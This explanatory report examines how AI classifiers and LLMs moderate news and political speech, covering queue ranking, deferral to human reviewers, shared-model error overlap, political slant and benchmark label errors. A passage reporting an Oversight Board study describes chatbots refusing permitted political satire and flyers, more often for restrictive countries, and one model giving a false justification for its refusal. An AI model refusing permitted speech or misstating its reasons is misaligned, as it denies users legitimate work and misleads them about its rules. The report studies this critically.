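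Calibration alone doesn't equalize error rates across languages either. If a classifier understands one language well, most of the posts it flags there may score around 0.95, and about 5 in 100 of those will be acceptable. In a language it understands poorly, flagged posts may score around 0.65, and about 35 in 100 will be acceptable. A demotion threshold of 0.60 would demote both groups of posts, even though both sets of scores are calibrated.

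### How Meta orders the queue

The review queue is usually longer than the reviewers can handle. Avadhanula, Abdul Baki and colleagues (2022), in *Bandits for Online Calibration*, describe how Meta ordered its queue at a time when about 15,000 people were reviewing more than 2 million items a day. Software removed the clearest violations. It ranked the rest using a measure called integrity value:

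integrity value = (predicted future views + constant) × severity

Severity is zero for an acceptable post and higher for more serious violations. The constant keeps a post with a very serious violation but few viewers from ranking at the bottom.

Nobody knows a post's severity until a reviewer has looked at it, so Meta predicts it using many risk models, each built for one type of violation, such as hate speech. The same score may mean quite different things in different models, so Meta rescales each model's scores to fit what reviewers have recently found, then uses the highest rescaled score.

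This is a "bandit" problem, named after the one-armed bandits in casinos. Meta learns whether a risk model was right only by having a reviewer check the post, just as a gambler learns what a machine pays only by playing it. The software adds a margin for uncertainty to each estimate, so posts flagged by a little-tested model move up the queue and reviewers find out how accurate it is. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of comparable reviews, so four times as many reviews cut it in half. Meta updated the estimates every five minutes and gave older decisions less weight, because people who break the rules keep changing their wording.

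In a test in August 2021, the method raised the total integrity value of reviewed posts by 13% compared with Meta's previous ranking, with the same reviewer capacity. The 95% confidence interval was wide, from 0.9% to 25.2%. Meta dropped the Dari, Pashto and Urdu markets partway through because of "world events". Kabul fell to the Taliban that month, so the test leaves out the markets where evidence of how the queue handles a sudden surge of news would be most useful.

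Integrity value doesn't count the benefit of clearing an acceptable post. This does little harm if posts stay up while they await review, as they seem to have done in the system Avadhanula and colleagues describe. But if a platform hides flagged posts until someone has reviewed them, ranking by integrity value puts the posts most likely to be acceptable last in the queue.

Other ranking rules are in use. *Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs* (Gocmen, Lykouris and colleagues, 2025), which has Meta co-authors, lists three: the probability of a violation alone, that probability times recent views, and that probability times predicted further views. Each rule sends a different one of these invented posts to the reviewer first.

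| Post | Probability of violation | Views in the last hour | Predicted further views | Probability × recent views | Probability × further views |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive reply | 0.95 | 10 | 20 | 9.5 | 19 |
| Clerk story | 0.83 | 400 | 600 | 332 | 498 |
| Celebrity video | 0.10 | 900 | 40,000 | 90 | 4,000 |

Gocmen and colleagues argue that the rule based on further views wastes reviewers' time on posts that might go viral but probably break no rules. The platform could wait an hour to see whether the video takes off. They propose adding recent views to predicted further views, but capping the prediction. With a cap of 1,000, the clerk story scores about 830 and the video 190, so the reporter gets a decision sooner. In simulations using real YouTube viewing histories and made-up violation probabilities, the method needed 11% to 20% fewer reviewer hours to prevent the same number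 of harmful views.

### Which posts reach a person

*Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026), a survey, describes a division of labour in which LLMs handle the easy cases and people handle those that depend on culture, intent or contested values, with an LLM supplying reasons. The plan is sensible if the system can recognise a hard case. If a classifier mistakes the quoted threat for a real one and gives the clerk story a score of 0.97, the case looks easy and no person reviews it.

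Platforms commonly send posts to review when their scores fall within a fixed band, such as 0.80 to 0.95. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) points out that a fixed band ignores how much harm varies within a category of posts. Posts that quote threats may be harmless on average but include a few dangerous ones, while mild insults may all be about equally borderline. A reviewer can do more good by checking the quotations, even if the insults score closer to the threshold.

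The band also ignores how busy the reviewers are. Lykouris and Weng propose admitting a post to the queue when

β × r × ℓ ≥ Q

Here r is the expected loss per hour or day if nobody reviews the post, ℓ is how long people will keep viewing it, Q is the number of similar posts already waiting, and β sets the balance between the two sides. The rule adapts to a surge, but it could give news too little priority. At the same daily loss, a story that people read for one day gets a thirtieth of the weight of a video that people watch for a month. To avoid this, a platform would have to count the story's readers accurately, since most of them arrive at once.

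Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, work out a similar rule for LLMs. The system should pass a case to a person when

(1 − accuracy) × cost of an error > cost of a review + cost of the added congestion

Accuracy here means how often the LLM is right at a given level of confidence. Suppose it is right 90% of the time on posts like the clerk story and each error carries a loss of 10 units, so the expected loss from trusting it is 1. On a quiet morning, the loss from a human review is 0.4, plus 0.3 from the congestion it adds. The total of 0.7 is less than 1, so a person reviews the post. On election night, the loss from congestion rises to 0.8, bringing the total to 1.2, so the LLM's answer stands.

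That is the right decision given those costs, but it also means that people withdraw from the process when the news matters most. A platform could offset this by assigning a higher cost to errors during an election, or by hiring more reviewers for that week.

When the LLM's answer stands, nobody checks it, so the system learns nothing from the case. In one of Lykouris and Weng's simulations, 95% of posts of one type were harmful, but people viewed them for a much shorter time than posts of another type competing for the same reviewer. A common learning method sent no posts of the first type to review in 100,000 rounds, so it never learned that most were harmful. Similarly, software could keep removing acceptable posts in a small language without a reviewer ever correcting it. Lykouris and Weng propose a separate, high-priority queue for posts whose labels would teach the system the most.

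Both papers assume that human reviewers are always right. This assumption keeps the mathematics manageable but leaves out misclassifications that involve value judgments, which more human review may only confirm.

The supply of reviewers matters in small languages too. According to Lykouris and Weng's account of Meta's practice, reviewers can take cases only from queues that match their skills, including their languages. In the illustration at the start, raising the false-positive rate from 1% to 3% roughly doubles the number of flagged posts in the minority language, from 3,880 to 7,840 a day. If the platform sends all 7,840 to review but has only enough reviewers who speak the language to handle 4,000 a day, the backlog grows by 3,840 posts a day.

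Tonneau and colleagues simulated this kind of staffing problem with their tweets. The classifiers were poor at giving verdicts but good at ranking, and about half of the hateful tweets fell in the top 3.2% of scores. If moderators reviewed the highest-scoring tweets first, about 1,000 of them could prevent much of the exposure to hate in German, while Arabic would need at least ten times as many for a similar result. They conclude that software should sort posts and people should judge them, and estimate that preventing 80% of the exposure in English would cost about 1.3% of the company's annual revenue. That is affordable, though Meta is moving in the opposite direction.

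### What a day's wait costs a news story

Suppose that interest in a story halves every six hours. If a platform hides the story for t hours and then releases it, the share of its audience still to come is

0.5^(t/6)

After one hour, 89% of the audience is left; after six hours, 50%; after twelve, 25%; and after a day, 6.25%. The six-hour half-life is only an illustration. People may read an investigation for weeks, while a notice that a polling place has moved is useless once the polls close.

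Leaving the post up during the wait preserves an innocent story's readership but lets a genuine threat spread. A threat that stays visible for 24 hours reaches 93.75% of its audience before anyone removes it. A platform with a day-long queue has to accept one of these harms or a share of both. If it demoted the post to half its normal reach for the day, an innocent story would lose about 47% of its readers and a real threat would still reach about half of its potential audience. A shorter queue reduces both harms.

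Speed is the best argument for letting LLMs review posts, and it holds even if they make more mistakes than people. In a hypothetical case, a classifier wrongly holds 100 acceptable news stories. Human reviewers clear 95 of them after 24 hours, when the stories have 6.25% of their readers left, so the reviewers save the equivalent of about six full audiences. An LLM that clears only 80 within a minute saves almost 80. If the human queue takes one hour, the reviewers save about 85 and do better than the LLM. Comparing error rates without waiting times can therefore miss most of what matters to a newsroom.

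### When platforms share a classifier

In Mr. Gates's day, a person whose story he rejected could take it to a rival paper. That helps only if the rival's editor might judge it differently.

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) is about algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. In its model, two firms each hire one person, ranking the candidates with either their own human evaluator or a shared algorithm that is more accurate. If both use the algorithm, the first firm to choose hires the top-ranked candidate and the second gets the runner-up from the same list. The second firm would often hire someone better by using its own evaluator, whose ranking is independent. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under certain conditions, each firm does best by using the algorithm whatever the other does, but both would hire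 better people on average if neither used it.

This result doesn't carry over directly to moderation, because a post can appear on every platform, while only one firm can hire a given candidate. Even for hiring, *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) bounds the loss in a related model and finds no grave risk to overall welfare.

The danger that does carry over is that everyone may reject the same person. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, call this systemic failure and measure it with a ratio:

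homogenization = observed rate of failure everywhere / rate expected if failures were independent

Suppose each of three platforms wrongly removes 2% of acceptable posts. If their mistakes are independent, all three will remove the same post 8 times in a million (0.02 × 0.02 × 0.02). If they use the same classifier with the same rule and threshold, all three will remove the same 20,000 posts in a million, 2,500 times as many.

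Partial sharing is nearly as bad. Suppose half of each platform's mistakes come from a blind spot that all three share, such as reading quoted threats as real ones, and the other half are random. All three platforms will then remove the same 10,000 or so of the million posts. If one platform removes a reporter's story, the chance that a second will remove it too is about 51%, compared with 2% if the mistakes were independent. Rewriting the story may not help, and if the reporter covers threats against officials every week, the platforms will probably misread the next article in the same way.

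Independent errors are an unrealistic baseline, since some posts are hard for anyone to judge and human reviewers share prejudices too. But Bommasani and colleagues also compared models trained on identical data with models trained on separate samples from the same source. The models trained on identical data generally failed the same individuals more often, even though error rates were nearly the same, so a company that checked only its own accuracy would not notice the overlap.

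Their results for shared base models were mixed. Image classifiers built on a common model failed the same people less often than classifiers trained from scratch. For text, mistakes overlapped most when developers trained only a small classifier on top of an unchanged base model, and less when they fine-tuned the base model. These models were small by today's standards, but if the pattern for text holds for LLMs, two platforms that only prompt the same model will share more mistakes than two that fine-tune it on their own reviewers' decisions.

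### Do different LLMs make the same mistakes?

Models from different companies may still make many of the same errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of several hundred LLMs to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random guessing. Models from the same company made more similar errors, as did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

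Other fields show the same pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, so the models that were right were sometimes outvoted. A platform that uses a second LLM to check the first may therefore catch far fewer errors than it expects.

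None of this measures moderation, and some of it can't be applied to moderation. When a classifier can answer only "violation" or "no violation", two models that are both wrong about a post must have given the same answer. It is more useful to measure how often they are wrong about the same posts. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023) measured such shared errors in nine commercial AI services, three for each of three tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a text. Often, about half of the cases that the best service got wrong were ones that both of its competitors also got wrong.

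*Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation* (Gomez, Machado and Monteiro Paes, 2024) raises the opposite worry. Equally accurate moderation models often disagree about the same post, so whether it stays up depends on which model the platform happened to choose. Both worries can be justified at once. In the example with the half-shared blind spot, about half of the posts that one platform wrongly removed would stay up on a second platform, and the rest would be removed there too.

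### The case for a shared model

A shared classifier that is more accurate than the ones it replaces can leave most authors better off, even if it removes more items from every platform at once. Suppose that people post the same million acceptable items to each of three platforms. If each platform has its own classifier that wrongly removes 3% of items, and the classifiers' errors are independent, the platforms make 90,000 wrongful removals on average, but only 27 items disappear from all three. If the platforms share one classifier that wrongly removes 1%, they make 30,000 wrongful removals, but 10,000 items disappear from all three.

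The shared classifier makes a third as many mistakes. It also leaves 10,000 items missing from at least one platform, down from about 87,000. For a newspaper that mainly needs its story on the platform where its readers are, this is a clear improvement. It is worse for the few whose posts disappear everywhere, especially a witness with no website or newspaper to fall back on.

Kim and colleagues found some support for the optimistic view in a hiring simulation. When each of 20 firms used a randomly chosen LLM to pick the top quarter of applicants, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with the 0.3% expected from independent random choices. Some of those applicants may simply have been unsuitable. But firms made the best hires of any arrangement tested when they used the latest models, which were more accurate and also more alike, so the gain in accuracy outweighed the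 loss of variety for the firms.

Platforms can also share a model but remove different posts, because each can set its own threshold. Suppose the model gives the clerk story a score of 0.83, and three platforms remove posts that score above 0.60, 0.80 and 0.95 respectively. The story stays up only on the third. A post disappears from every platform only if its score exceeds the highest threshold.

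## Controlled tests on news and political text

If a classifier labels the clerk story a violent threat, a controlled test can separate the possible causes by changing one and keeping the rest the same. The classifier may have inherited the values of its base model, as critics often say of classifiers. The platform's rule might also lack an exception for news, an engineer might have set the threshold too low, or the people who built the test might have counted every quoted threat as a violation.

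### Five routes into a label

An LLM's labels can reflect the judgments of the people who built it, wrote its instructions or produced the text it learned from. Those judgments can affect its labels in at least five ways, and each needs its own experiment.

| Route | What to change | What to keep the same |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text, the mass of writing from which a model first learns language | The political slant of the text | The model's design and all later training |
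| Safety fine-tuning, later training to avoid harmful output | Whether the model has had it | The base model and the prompt |
| The developer's harm categories | The list of harms | The model and the posts |
| The policy prompt | The wording of the rule, or the role it gives the model | The model and the posts |
| An LLM's labels, used to train a smaller classifier | The LLM that supplies the labels | The small model and the posts |

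Researchers have run the pretraining-text experiment, though with small models, and a version of the policy-prompt experiment. The evidence on safety fine-tuning and harm categories comes mostly from comparing finished products, which also differ in other ways. For the last row, a platform could train the same small classifier twice, on labels from two different LLMs, and check whether each copy repeats the mistakes of the LLM that labeled its data. None of the studies below did this, even though some platforms use small classifiers trained on LLM labels.

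Two models can also disagree because one is stricter. Suppose both screen 1,000 acceptable news stories, 500 about scandals in each of two parties, and model A flags 20 from each half. If model B flags 40 from each half, it is stricter, and raising its threshold would reduce its flags to A's level. But if B flags 8 stories about one party and 32 about the other, it flags the same total as A with a slant that no single threshold can remove.

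### Changing the training text

The cleanest evidence that a slant can pass from training text into labels comes from RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019 that is now obsolete. In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) made four copies of RoBERTa and trained each further on one kind of text, with potentially hateful passages filtered out: left-leaning news, right-leaning news, left-leaning Reddit forums or right-leaning ones. They then trained all four copies and the original on the same examples of hate speech and the same fact-checked political claims, so any difference in the labels had to come from the extra text.

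They used the Political Compass to test whether that text had shifted the models. This questionnaire has 62 statements and gives scores on an economic axis and a social axis, each running from −10 to 10. On the social axis, the copy trained on left-leaning Reddit moved from 2.97 (mildly conservative) to −3.03 (mildly liberal). Most of the other shifts were small.

On hate speech, the four copies were almost equally good overall, with balanced accuracy between 88.3% and 88.8% on one of the two datasets. (Balanced accuracy gives hateful and acceptable text equal weight.) They differed more when the scores were split by the group under attack:

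| Target of the hate speech | Left news | Left Reddit | Right news | Right Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black people | 89.9 | 89.8 | 88.8 | 88.0 |
| LGBTQ+ people | 90.2 | 90.0 | 88.9 | 88.4 |
| White people | 86.2 | 85.1 | 86.4 | 86.9 |
| Men | 85.6 | 86.2 | 86.9 | 83.7 |

The copies trained on left-leaning text were better at detecting hate against Black and LGBTQ+ people, while those trained on right-leaning text were slightly better at detecting hate against white people. Feng and colleagues report the same advantage for right-leaning text on hate against men, but the copy trained on right-leaning Reddit scored lowest of the four in that category. Most of these gaps are only a point or two.

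The test on political claims is closer to journalism. Copies trained on left-leaning text were stricter with false claims from right-leaning outlets and more lenient with those from outlets such as CNN and The New York Times. Copies trained on right-leaning text showed the opposite pattern. In one example, Bernie Sanders said that people in Flint were paying three times as much for poisoned water as he paid for clean water in Vermont. The dataset labels this claim false. Both right-trained copies also classified it as false, but both left-trained copies classified it as true. The results were reversed for a claim by Donald Trump that crime was reaching record levels, which the dataset also labels false. The original RoBERTa classified both claims as false.

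Some of the gap may reflect lower overall accuracy, since the copy trained on right-leaning Reddit scored 86.0% on these claims, against 88.8% for the original. But the copies also made different mistakes, which partly cancelled out when Feng and colleagues combined the models into one classifier. Its balanced accuracy was 90.9%, compared with an average of 87.2% for single models. A platform worried about slant could also combine several LLMs, although their errors tend to overlap.

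RoBERTa had no safety fine-tuning and couldn't follow a written rule. Developers of modern LLMs train them on far more text and may then work to reduce political slant, as Anthropic says it does with Claude. The experiment therefore shows that training text can slant a classifier's decisions, but not how much slant remains in the models of 2026.

### Rating the outlet

A classifier given a link may also rate a story by its publisher. *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings by Large Language Models* (Yang and Menczer, 2025) compared experts' ratings of news outlets with those of nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta. The models' ratings had an average rank correlation of 0.79 with one another but only 0.50 with the experts', where 1 means that two raters put the outlets in the same order. The models' ratings of US outlets leaned liberal, and giving a model a partisan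 role shifted its ratings towards that side. Larger models more often gave no rating because they had too little information about an outlet, as would probably happen with a small-town newspaper.

*The Simulation of Judgment in LLMs* (Loru et al., 2025) compared six models' ratings of news sites with those of two rating services, NewsGuard and Media Bias/Fact Check. The models' ratings were often close to the experts', but the models seemed to rely more on associations between words than on the checks a person would make. If so, they could rate a well-written fake news site above an honest but clumsily written local one. Neither study tested a moderation label, so the results matter for reach only if a platform uses such ratings or lets its classifier see the outlet's name.

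### Giving the model a political role

A single sentence in the prompt can tell a large model to answer as a partisan, which avoids the expense of retraining it on partisan text. In *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*, Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025) did this with six open models, including Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, both from 2024. Each model took the Political Compass test as each of 200,000 invented people. The researchers then picked the roles with the most extreme answers, in groups of 400, and had the models label posts in those roles.

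Accuracy hardly changed between political roles. On 10,000 texts, some hateful and some not, the largest model, Llama 3.1 70B, was right 78.9% of the time in roles from the authoritarian right and 77.9% in roles from the libertarian left. But it flagged 31.5% of the texts in the right-wing roles and 36.7% in the left-wing ones, a difference of 520 texts. The published rates imply that in the left-wing roles it wrongly flagged about 310 more acceptable texts and caught about 210 more hateful ones, so the two changes largely offset each other in the accuracy figure.

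Civelli and colleagues then used 688 Reddit posts that attack political groups, all labeled hateful in the dataset. This table shows the share of posts each model flagged in left-wing and right-wing roles.

| Group under attack | Llama 8B, left | Llama 8B, right | Llama 70B, left | Llama 70B, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 54.8% | 41.5% | 64.9% | 49.0% |
| Left-wingers | 60.5% | 42.0% | 61.2% | 41.4% |
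| Republicans | 51.2% | 40.6% | 55.5% | 68.0% |
| Right-wingers | 56.6% | 42.5% | 63.1% | 75.9% |

With the small model, the left-wing roles flagged more of everything, mainly because they were stricter, and a higher threshold could remove most of that difference. With the large model, the roles on each side flagged more attacks on their own side and fewer on the other. Qwen2.5 32B showed the same pattern more weakly. No common threshold can correct this, because raising it to suit one party would make the results worse for the other. Llama 70B gave only 25 of the 688 posts the same label in every role.

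A more capable model may be better at playing the role, which would explain why the slant grew with model size. However, the comparison involves only three text models from two families.

These results show that a prompt can change the labels a model assigns. They don't show that Llama or Qwen has a political slant without an assigned role. The Reddit test also can't measure wrongful removals, because it contains no acceptable posts. Platforms are unlikely to tell a classifier to act as an extremist, so it would be more useful to know how much milder instructions affect labels. A policy prompt that opens with "You are a cautious safety officer" also gives the model a role, though its writer may consider the phrase harmless padding.

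### Before and after safety training

Journalists might expect safety fine-tuning to cause the most trouble, because a model trained to avoid violent and hateful language could wrongly flag a story that quotes it. Early tests gave this some support. *Don't Go To Extremes* (2024) found Llama 2, Mixtral and GPT-3.5 Turbo too sensitive when detecting implicit hate speech, which avoids slurs and open threats. The usual measures of a model's confidence also did not reliably separate its right answers from its wrong ones.

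A newer comparison suggests the opposite. Selvaganapathy and Nasim (2026), in *Confident, Calibrated, or Complicit*, tested ordinary "censored" models against "uncensored" ones that have had little safety training. The censored models classified hate speech correctly 69.0% of the time, compared with 64.1% for the uncensored ones. In a new version of the persona experiment, the uncensored models' judgments also shifted more with the political role.

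The censored and uncensored models differ in more than their safety training, and Selvaganapathy and Nasim don't attribute the gap to that training alone. Isolating the effect of safety training would require running two copies of the same model, one saved before safety fine-tuning and one after, on the same news stories with the same policy prompt. Developers have such copies and could easily run this test.

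All the models in the study, censored or not, failed to understand irony and were overconfident. A platform that used their stated confidence to decide which posts need human review could therefore fail to send misread satire to a reviewer.

There is also evidence that safety training can make a model disregard what a text says. Deng, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The Wrong Kind of Right*, studied stereotypes and found that models sometimes reject a conclusion even when the text explicitly supports it. They call this misfired alignment. A classifier with a similar fault might treat a threat as the reporter's own, even when the report attributes it with words such as "the caller told the clerk". Testing for that would take a few hundred pairs of posts. In each pair, one post would contain only a threat, and the other would contain the same threat inside a news report with a named speaker.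 If a classifier gives both posts nearly the same score, it is ignoring the attribution.

### The same sentences in seven systems

Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, tested finished products on identical text. They generated about 1.3 million sentences from templates such as "All [group] are [insult]", some followed by a call to exclude or harm the group. The 125 groups included religions, races, political camps, occupations and people with particular interests. Because every group got the same insults, a difference in results between two groups can't come from the rest of the sentence.

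The seven systems were Perspective API, the moderation services of OpenAI and Mistral (models sold specifically to screen text), and four general-purpose LLMs: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3. The average score for the hateful sentences ranged from 0.514 with Perspective to 0.943 with Mistral's moderation service.

Part of that range comes from differences in scale. Perspective's score measures toxicity, while a moderation service returns its confidence that a text falls into a prohibited category, so the two numbers need not match. The cut-offs also differ. Judging from the data, Mistral's service flags a sentence as hateful above about 0.63 and OpenAI's above about 0.40, so only OpenAI's would flag a sentence that scored 0.5 on both.

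Comparing two groups within the same system avoids the problem of scale. These are average scores for the same insults aimed at two groups that come up often in political arguments:

| System | "Woke people" | Christians | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral moderation service | 0.943 | 0.970 | 0.027 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.646 | 0.711 | 0.065 |
| Perspective API | 0.508 | 0.588 | 0.080 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.538 | 0.642 | 0.104 |
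| GPT-4o | 0.464 | 0.588 | 0.124 |
| OpenAI moderation service | 0.417 | 0.814 | 0.397 |

All six systems scored insults against Christians higher than insults against "woke" people, and OpenAI's moderation service showed by far the largest gap. The gap more likely reflects how hate speech is defined than a conservative slant in the model. Platforms usually define hate speech as an attack on people for a protected characteristic, such as religion or race, and being "woke" isn't one, so a service built around that definition should score the two groups differently. Consistent with this, insults based on sexual orientation averaged 0.822 across all systems, while those against interest groups, such as animal rights activists, averaged 0.500. Either way, the scores reflect a value judgment, but one that a company can write down and defend in public.

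The general-purpose LLMs also classified each sentence they scored as hate speech or not, and the score at which the answer changed to "yes" depended on the group. For Mistral Large, this threshold was around 0.4 for Christians and around 0.5 for Asians, so a sentence scoring 0.45 would count as hate speech against Christians but not against Asians. This discrepancy is harder to defend than a difference in the definition, because it is undocumented and an engineer who sets one threshold for every group will never see it.

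Fasching and Lelkes left any definition of hate speech out of their prompts to see what each model would do by default. Their study is therefore good evidence that base models differ, but weaker evidence about a platform that supplies a detailed policy. Repeating the test with one policy prompt for all four LLMs would show how much of the disagreement a written rule removes. If the rule removed most of it, the right response to a biased label would be to rewrite the rule; otherwise, the platform would have to examine the model.

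### Praise, slurs and the problem of "positive" text

A smaller part of the data consists of friendly or neutral sentences, where wrongful flags would show up. Most systems handled friendly sentences without slurs well, with average scores below 0.02, while Mistral's moderation service and Perspective averaged around 0.1.

Some of these "false positives" are debatable. Mistral's service gave scores above 0.99 to sentences that praise members of the Ku Klux Klan, while OpenAI's gave them 0.03. Fasching and Lelkes count the high scores as mistakes because the sentences are positive. Many moderators would say that Mistral's scores were right, since praise for the Klan is a kind of hate speech. But a system that reacts to the group's name could wrongly flag a newspaper's weekly reporting on the Klan.

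The systems split again over sentences such as "All [slur] are great people." When the slur was against Black people, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave scores of 0.855 to 0.998 and OpenAI's moderation service gave 0.018 to 0.142. The slur alone seemed to determine Claude's score, whereas OpenAI's service gave more weight to the rest of the sentence. A court reporter quoting a slur from testimony would prefer OpenAI's approach, as would people who use a reclaimed slur about themselves, but someone targeted with sarcastic praise might prefer Claude's.

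The LLMs in this study date from 2024, and several newer generations have since been released. Fasching said in the Annenberg School for Communication's *AI Platforms Are Inconsistent in Detecting Hate Speech* that Facebook, Instagram and X don't make clear which models they use, but are very likely using or considering systems like these. Since then, news reports have linked Meta's moderation to Gemini and Muse Spark, and X's code refers to Gemma and Grok, none of which is among the seven systems in the study. The finding that systems disagree may well apply to these models too, but the scores for particular groups shouldn't be expected to.

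Template sentences also differ greatly from journalism because they lack a speaker, a date, quotation marks and a later paragraph explaining why an insult is in the story. Fasching and Lelkes are now comparing the systems' scores with people's perceptions of hate speech. This should help show which system's disagreements matter to readers.

### When the answer key is wrong

Some apparent failures come from the test's labels. During the Occupy Central protests in Hong Kong, a tweet reported that more tear gas had been fired in Admiralty while the crowd yelled "peace and harmony". It reads like a line from a live news blog, but the benchmark put together for *Towards Safer AI Moderation* (Machlovi, Saleki and colleagues, 2025) gives "unsafe" as the correct label.

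The tweet comes from a dataset that political researchers made to measure peaceful and violent protest, with categories for the use of force and for peace. Machlovi and colleagues merged this dataset with nine others and had to reduce every category to "safe" or "unsafe". They put "force" under "unsafe", so a label that had described events on the street was now used to mark text as harmful.

The guard models Llama Guard and ShieldGemma both labeled the tweet safe, which the benchmark counted as wrong. OpenAI's moderation service and SafePhi, a model that the researchers trained on their own merged data, labeled it unsafe, which counted as correct. SafePhi's macro F1 score on the whole benchmark was 0.89, compared with 0.77 for OpenAI's service and 0.74 for Llama Guard. Macro F1 combines precision and recall and gives both classes equal weight. Some of SafePhi's lead must come from having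 learned how this benchmark labels text, including protest news.

Protest tweets make up only about 2% of the merged data, so they can't account for much of the gap in the scores. But a platform that chose its classifier by benchmark score could end up with one that flags reports of police violence because the benchmark rewarded it, even if nothing in the base model or the written policy called for it. Anyone comparing models for use on news should read a few dozen of the supposed errors before trusting the overall score.

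### Chatbots asked to criticise governments

In the largest political test of recent models, the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), researchers asked ten LLMs from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI to criticise leaders and governments, rather than to classify text. They ran the test in March 2026 through developer interfaces, with the cloud providers' extra safety filters off. They sent all the requests in English from an address in Australia.

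The Board chose five places that actively punish criticism of the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that don't (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US). In each, the targets were a named leader, an office such as "the King", a governing institution or party, and the government as a whole. Of the seven requests, two were for critical material (a protest flyer and a satirical limerick) and three were for a yes-or-no opinion, such as whether the user should support the government. The other two were for a justification of violence and a limerick depicting it. With five repetitions, the test produced 13,524 responses after some technical failures.

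| Task | Refused, permissive places | Refused, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Flyers and limericks | 14% | 34% |
| Opinions | 41% | 41% |
| Violent content | 94% | 92% |

An LLM classifier sorted the responses into refusals and answers, and agreed with human reviewers on 97% of a test sample. The Board had written a separate definition of refusal for each request and refined the instructions until the classifier got nearly all the training examples right. This is some of the better evidence in favour of LLM classifiers, though judging whether a model wrote a flyer is much easier than judging whether a post is a threat.

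The models differed widely around this average. Grok 4 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash never refused a flyer or limerick. GPT-5.2 refused 23% of the time for the permissive places and 24% for the restrictive ones. The gap was much larger for Llama 4 Maverick (0% and 30%), Gemini 3 Pro (1% and 30%) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (16% and 59%). Since some of the best-known models show little or no gap, the gap isn't an unavoidable result of training on the world's text.

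The explanations that came with the refusals were unreliable. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined four of five requests for a flyer against President Erdoğan of Turkey, once adding, "This applies to any political figure, regardless of country." But it wrote all five flyers requested against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles. If an LLM classifier gave a reporter a similarly false reason for demoting a story, the reporter would waste the appeal on a rule that doesn't exist.

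The Board found a link between restrictive laws and refusals, but couldn't establish the cause. With only five countries in each group, other differences between the groups could be responsible. Protesting in Saudi Arabia is dangerous, and a model trained to avoid putting people at risk might refuse for that reason. The pattern doesn't look like sympathy for autocrats, because models often cited the danger to the user when they advised against joining a protest in a restrictive country, and in general they were more likely to recommend supporting the permissive governments.

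Taiwan is an exception to the pattern. Claude Opus 4.1 refused 82.5% of requests for critical material about Taiwan, compared with 47.5% for the other permissive places. Taiwanese law strongly protects speech, so it can't explain the higher refusal rate. The models may have learned to treat Taiwan as a sensitive subject from text about its dispute with China, or from fine-tuning examples.

Governments could also influence models more directly through pretraining text. PBS's *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* describes a separate study in which researchers at American universities asked chatbots questions in several languages. They found that US-built models are vulnerable to foreign controls when trained on non-English text that governments have influenced. For platforms that moderate in those languages, this may be a bigger concern than any result from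 the Board's English test.

### From refusals to labels

A model that refuses to write a flyer against the King of Thailand might still label someone else's flyer correctly, because a developer may train a model to be careful about what it writes without changing how it classifies other people's text. In the Board's own results, the same models, asked about the same leaders, showed a gap of 20 percentage points for flyers and limericks but none for one-word opinions. There is therefore little reason to assume that the gap extends to risk labels.

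*Redirected, Not Removed* (2026), a study of stereotypes in newer models, gives another reason for caution. It found that safety-trained models such as Claude Haiku and GPT-5.4-mini suppressed stereotypes in tasks that looked like tests of bias, but not in other tasks that the same stereotypes could affect. Grok 4.1, which had less safety training, gave stereotyped answers on all the tasks. Although a chatbot's refusals may exaggerate the problem in a classifier, its careful, balanced answers may also hide one.

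Fasching and Lelkes found that Mistral Large often refused to give any score when a sentence about certain groups contained a slur. A platform that uses the model for moderation then needs a rule for posts without a score. Treating them as violations penalizes people who quote slurs, while treating them as safe lets through some of the worst abuse. An engineer probably chose one of these defaults while writing the error handling, without thinking of it as a decision about speech.

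The Board could test the connection with material it already has. The ten models wrote nearly 3,000 flyers and limericks critical of governments. The Board could give these back to the same models with a policy prompt that permits political criticism and bans threats, set the thresholds so that every model flags the same share of texts overall, and compare the results for Thailand with those for the UK. A model that refused to write about the Thai king but labels other models' flyers about him fairly would be safe to use as a classifier in this respect. If it flagged the flyers about Thailand more often, they might simply be harsher, so the next step would be to swap "Thailand" and "the UK" in otherwise identical texts.

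## Controlled tests on minority languages, dialects and reclaimed words

Fasching and Lelkes ran their tests only in English, as did the Oversight Board. But in the discussion under the clerk story, one neighbour might reply in African American English, another in Welsh, and a third might greet a friend with a slur that both use about themselves. A classifier can fail these people by flagging their harmless replies or by missing abuse aimed at them, and researchers have found many cases of both.

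### Nine systems and three slurs

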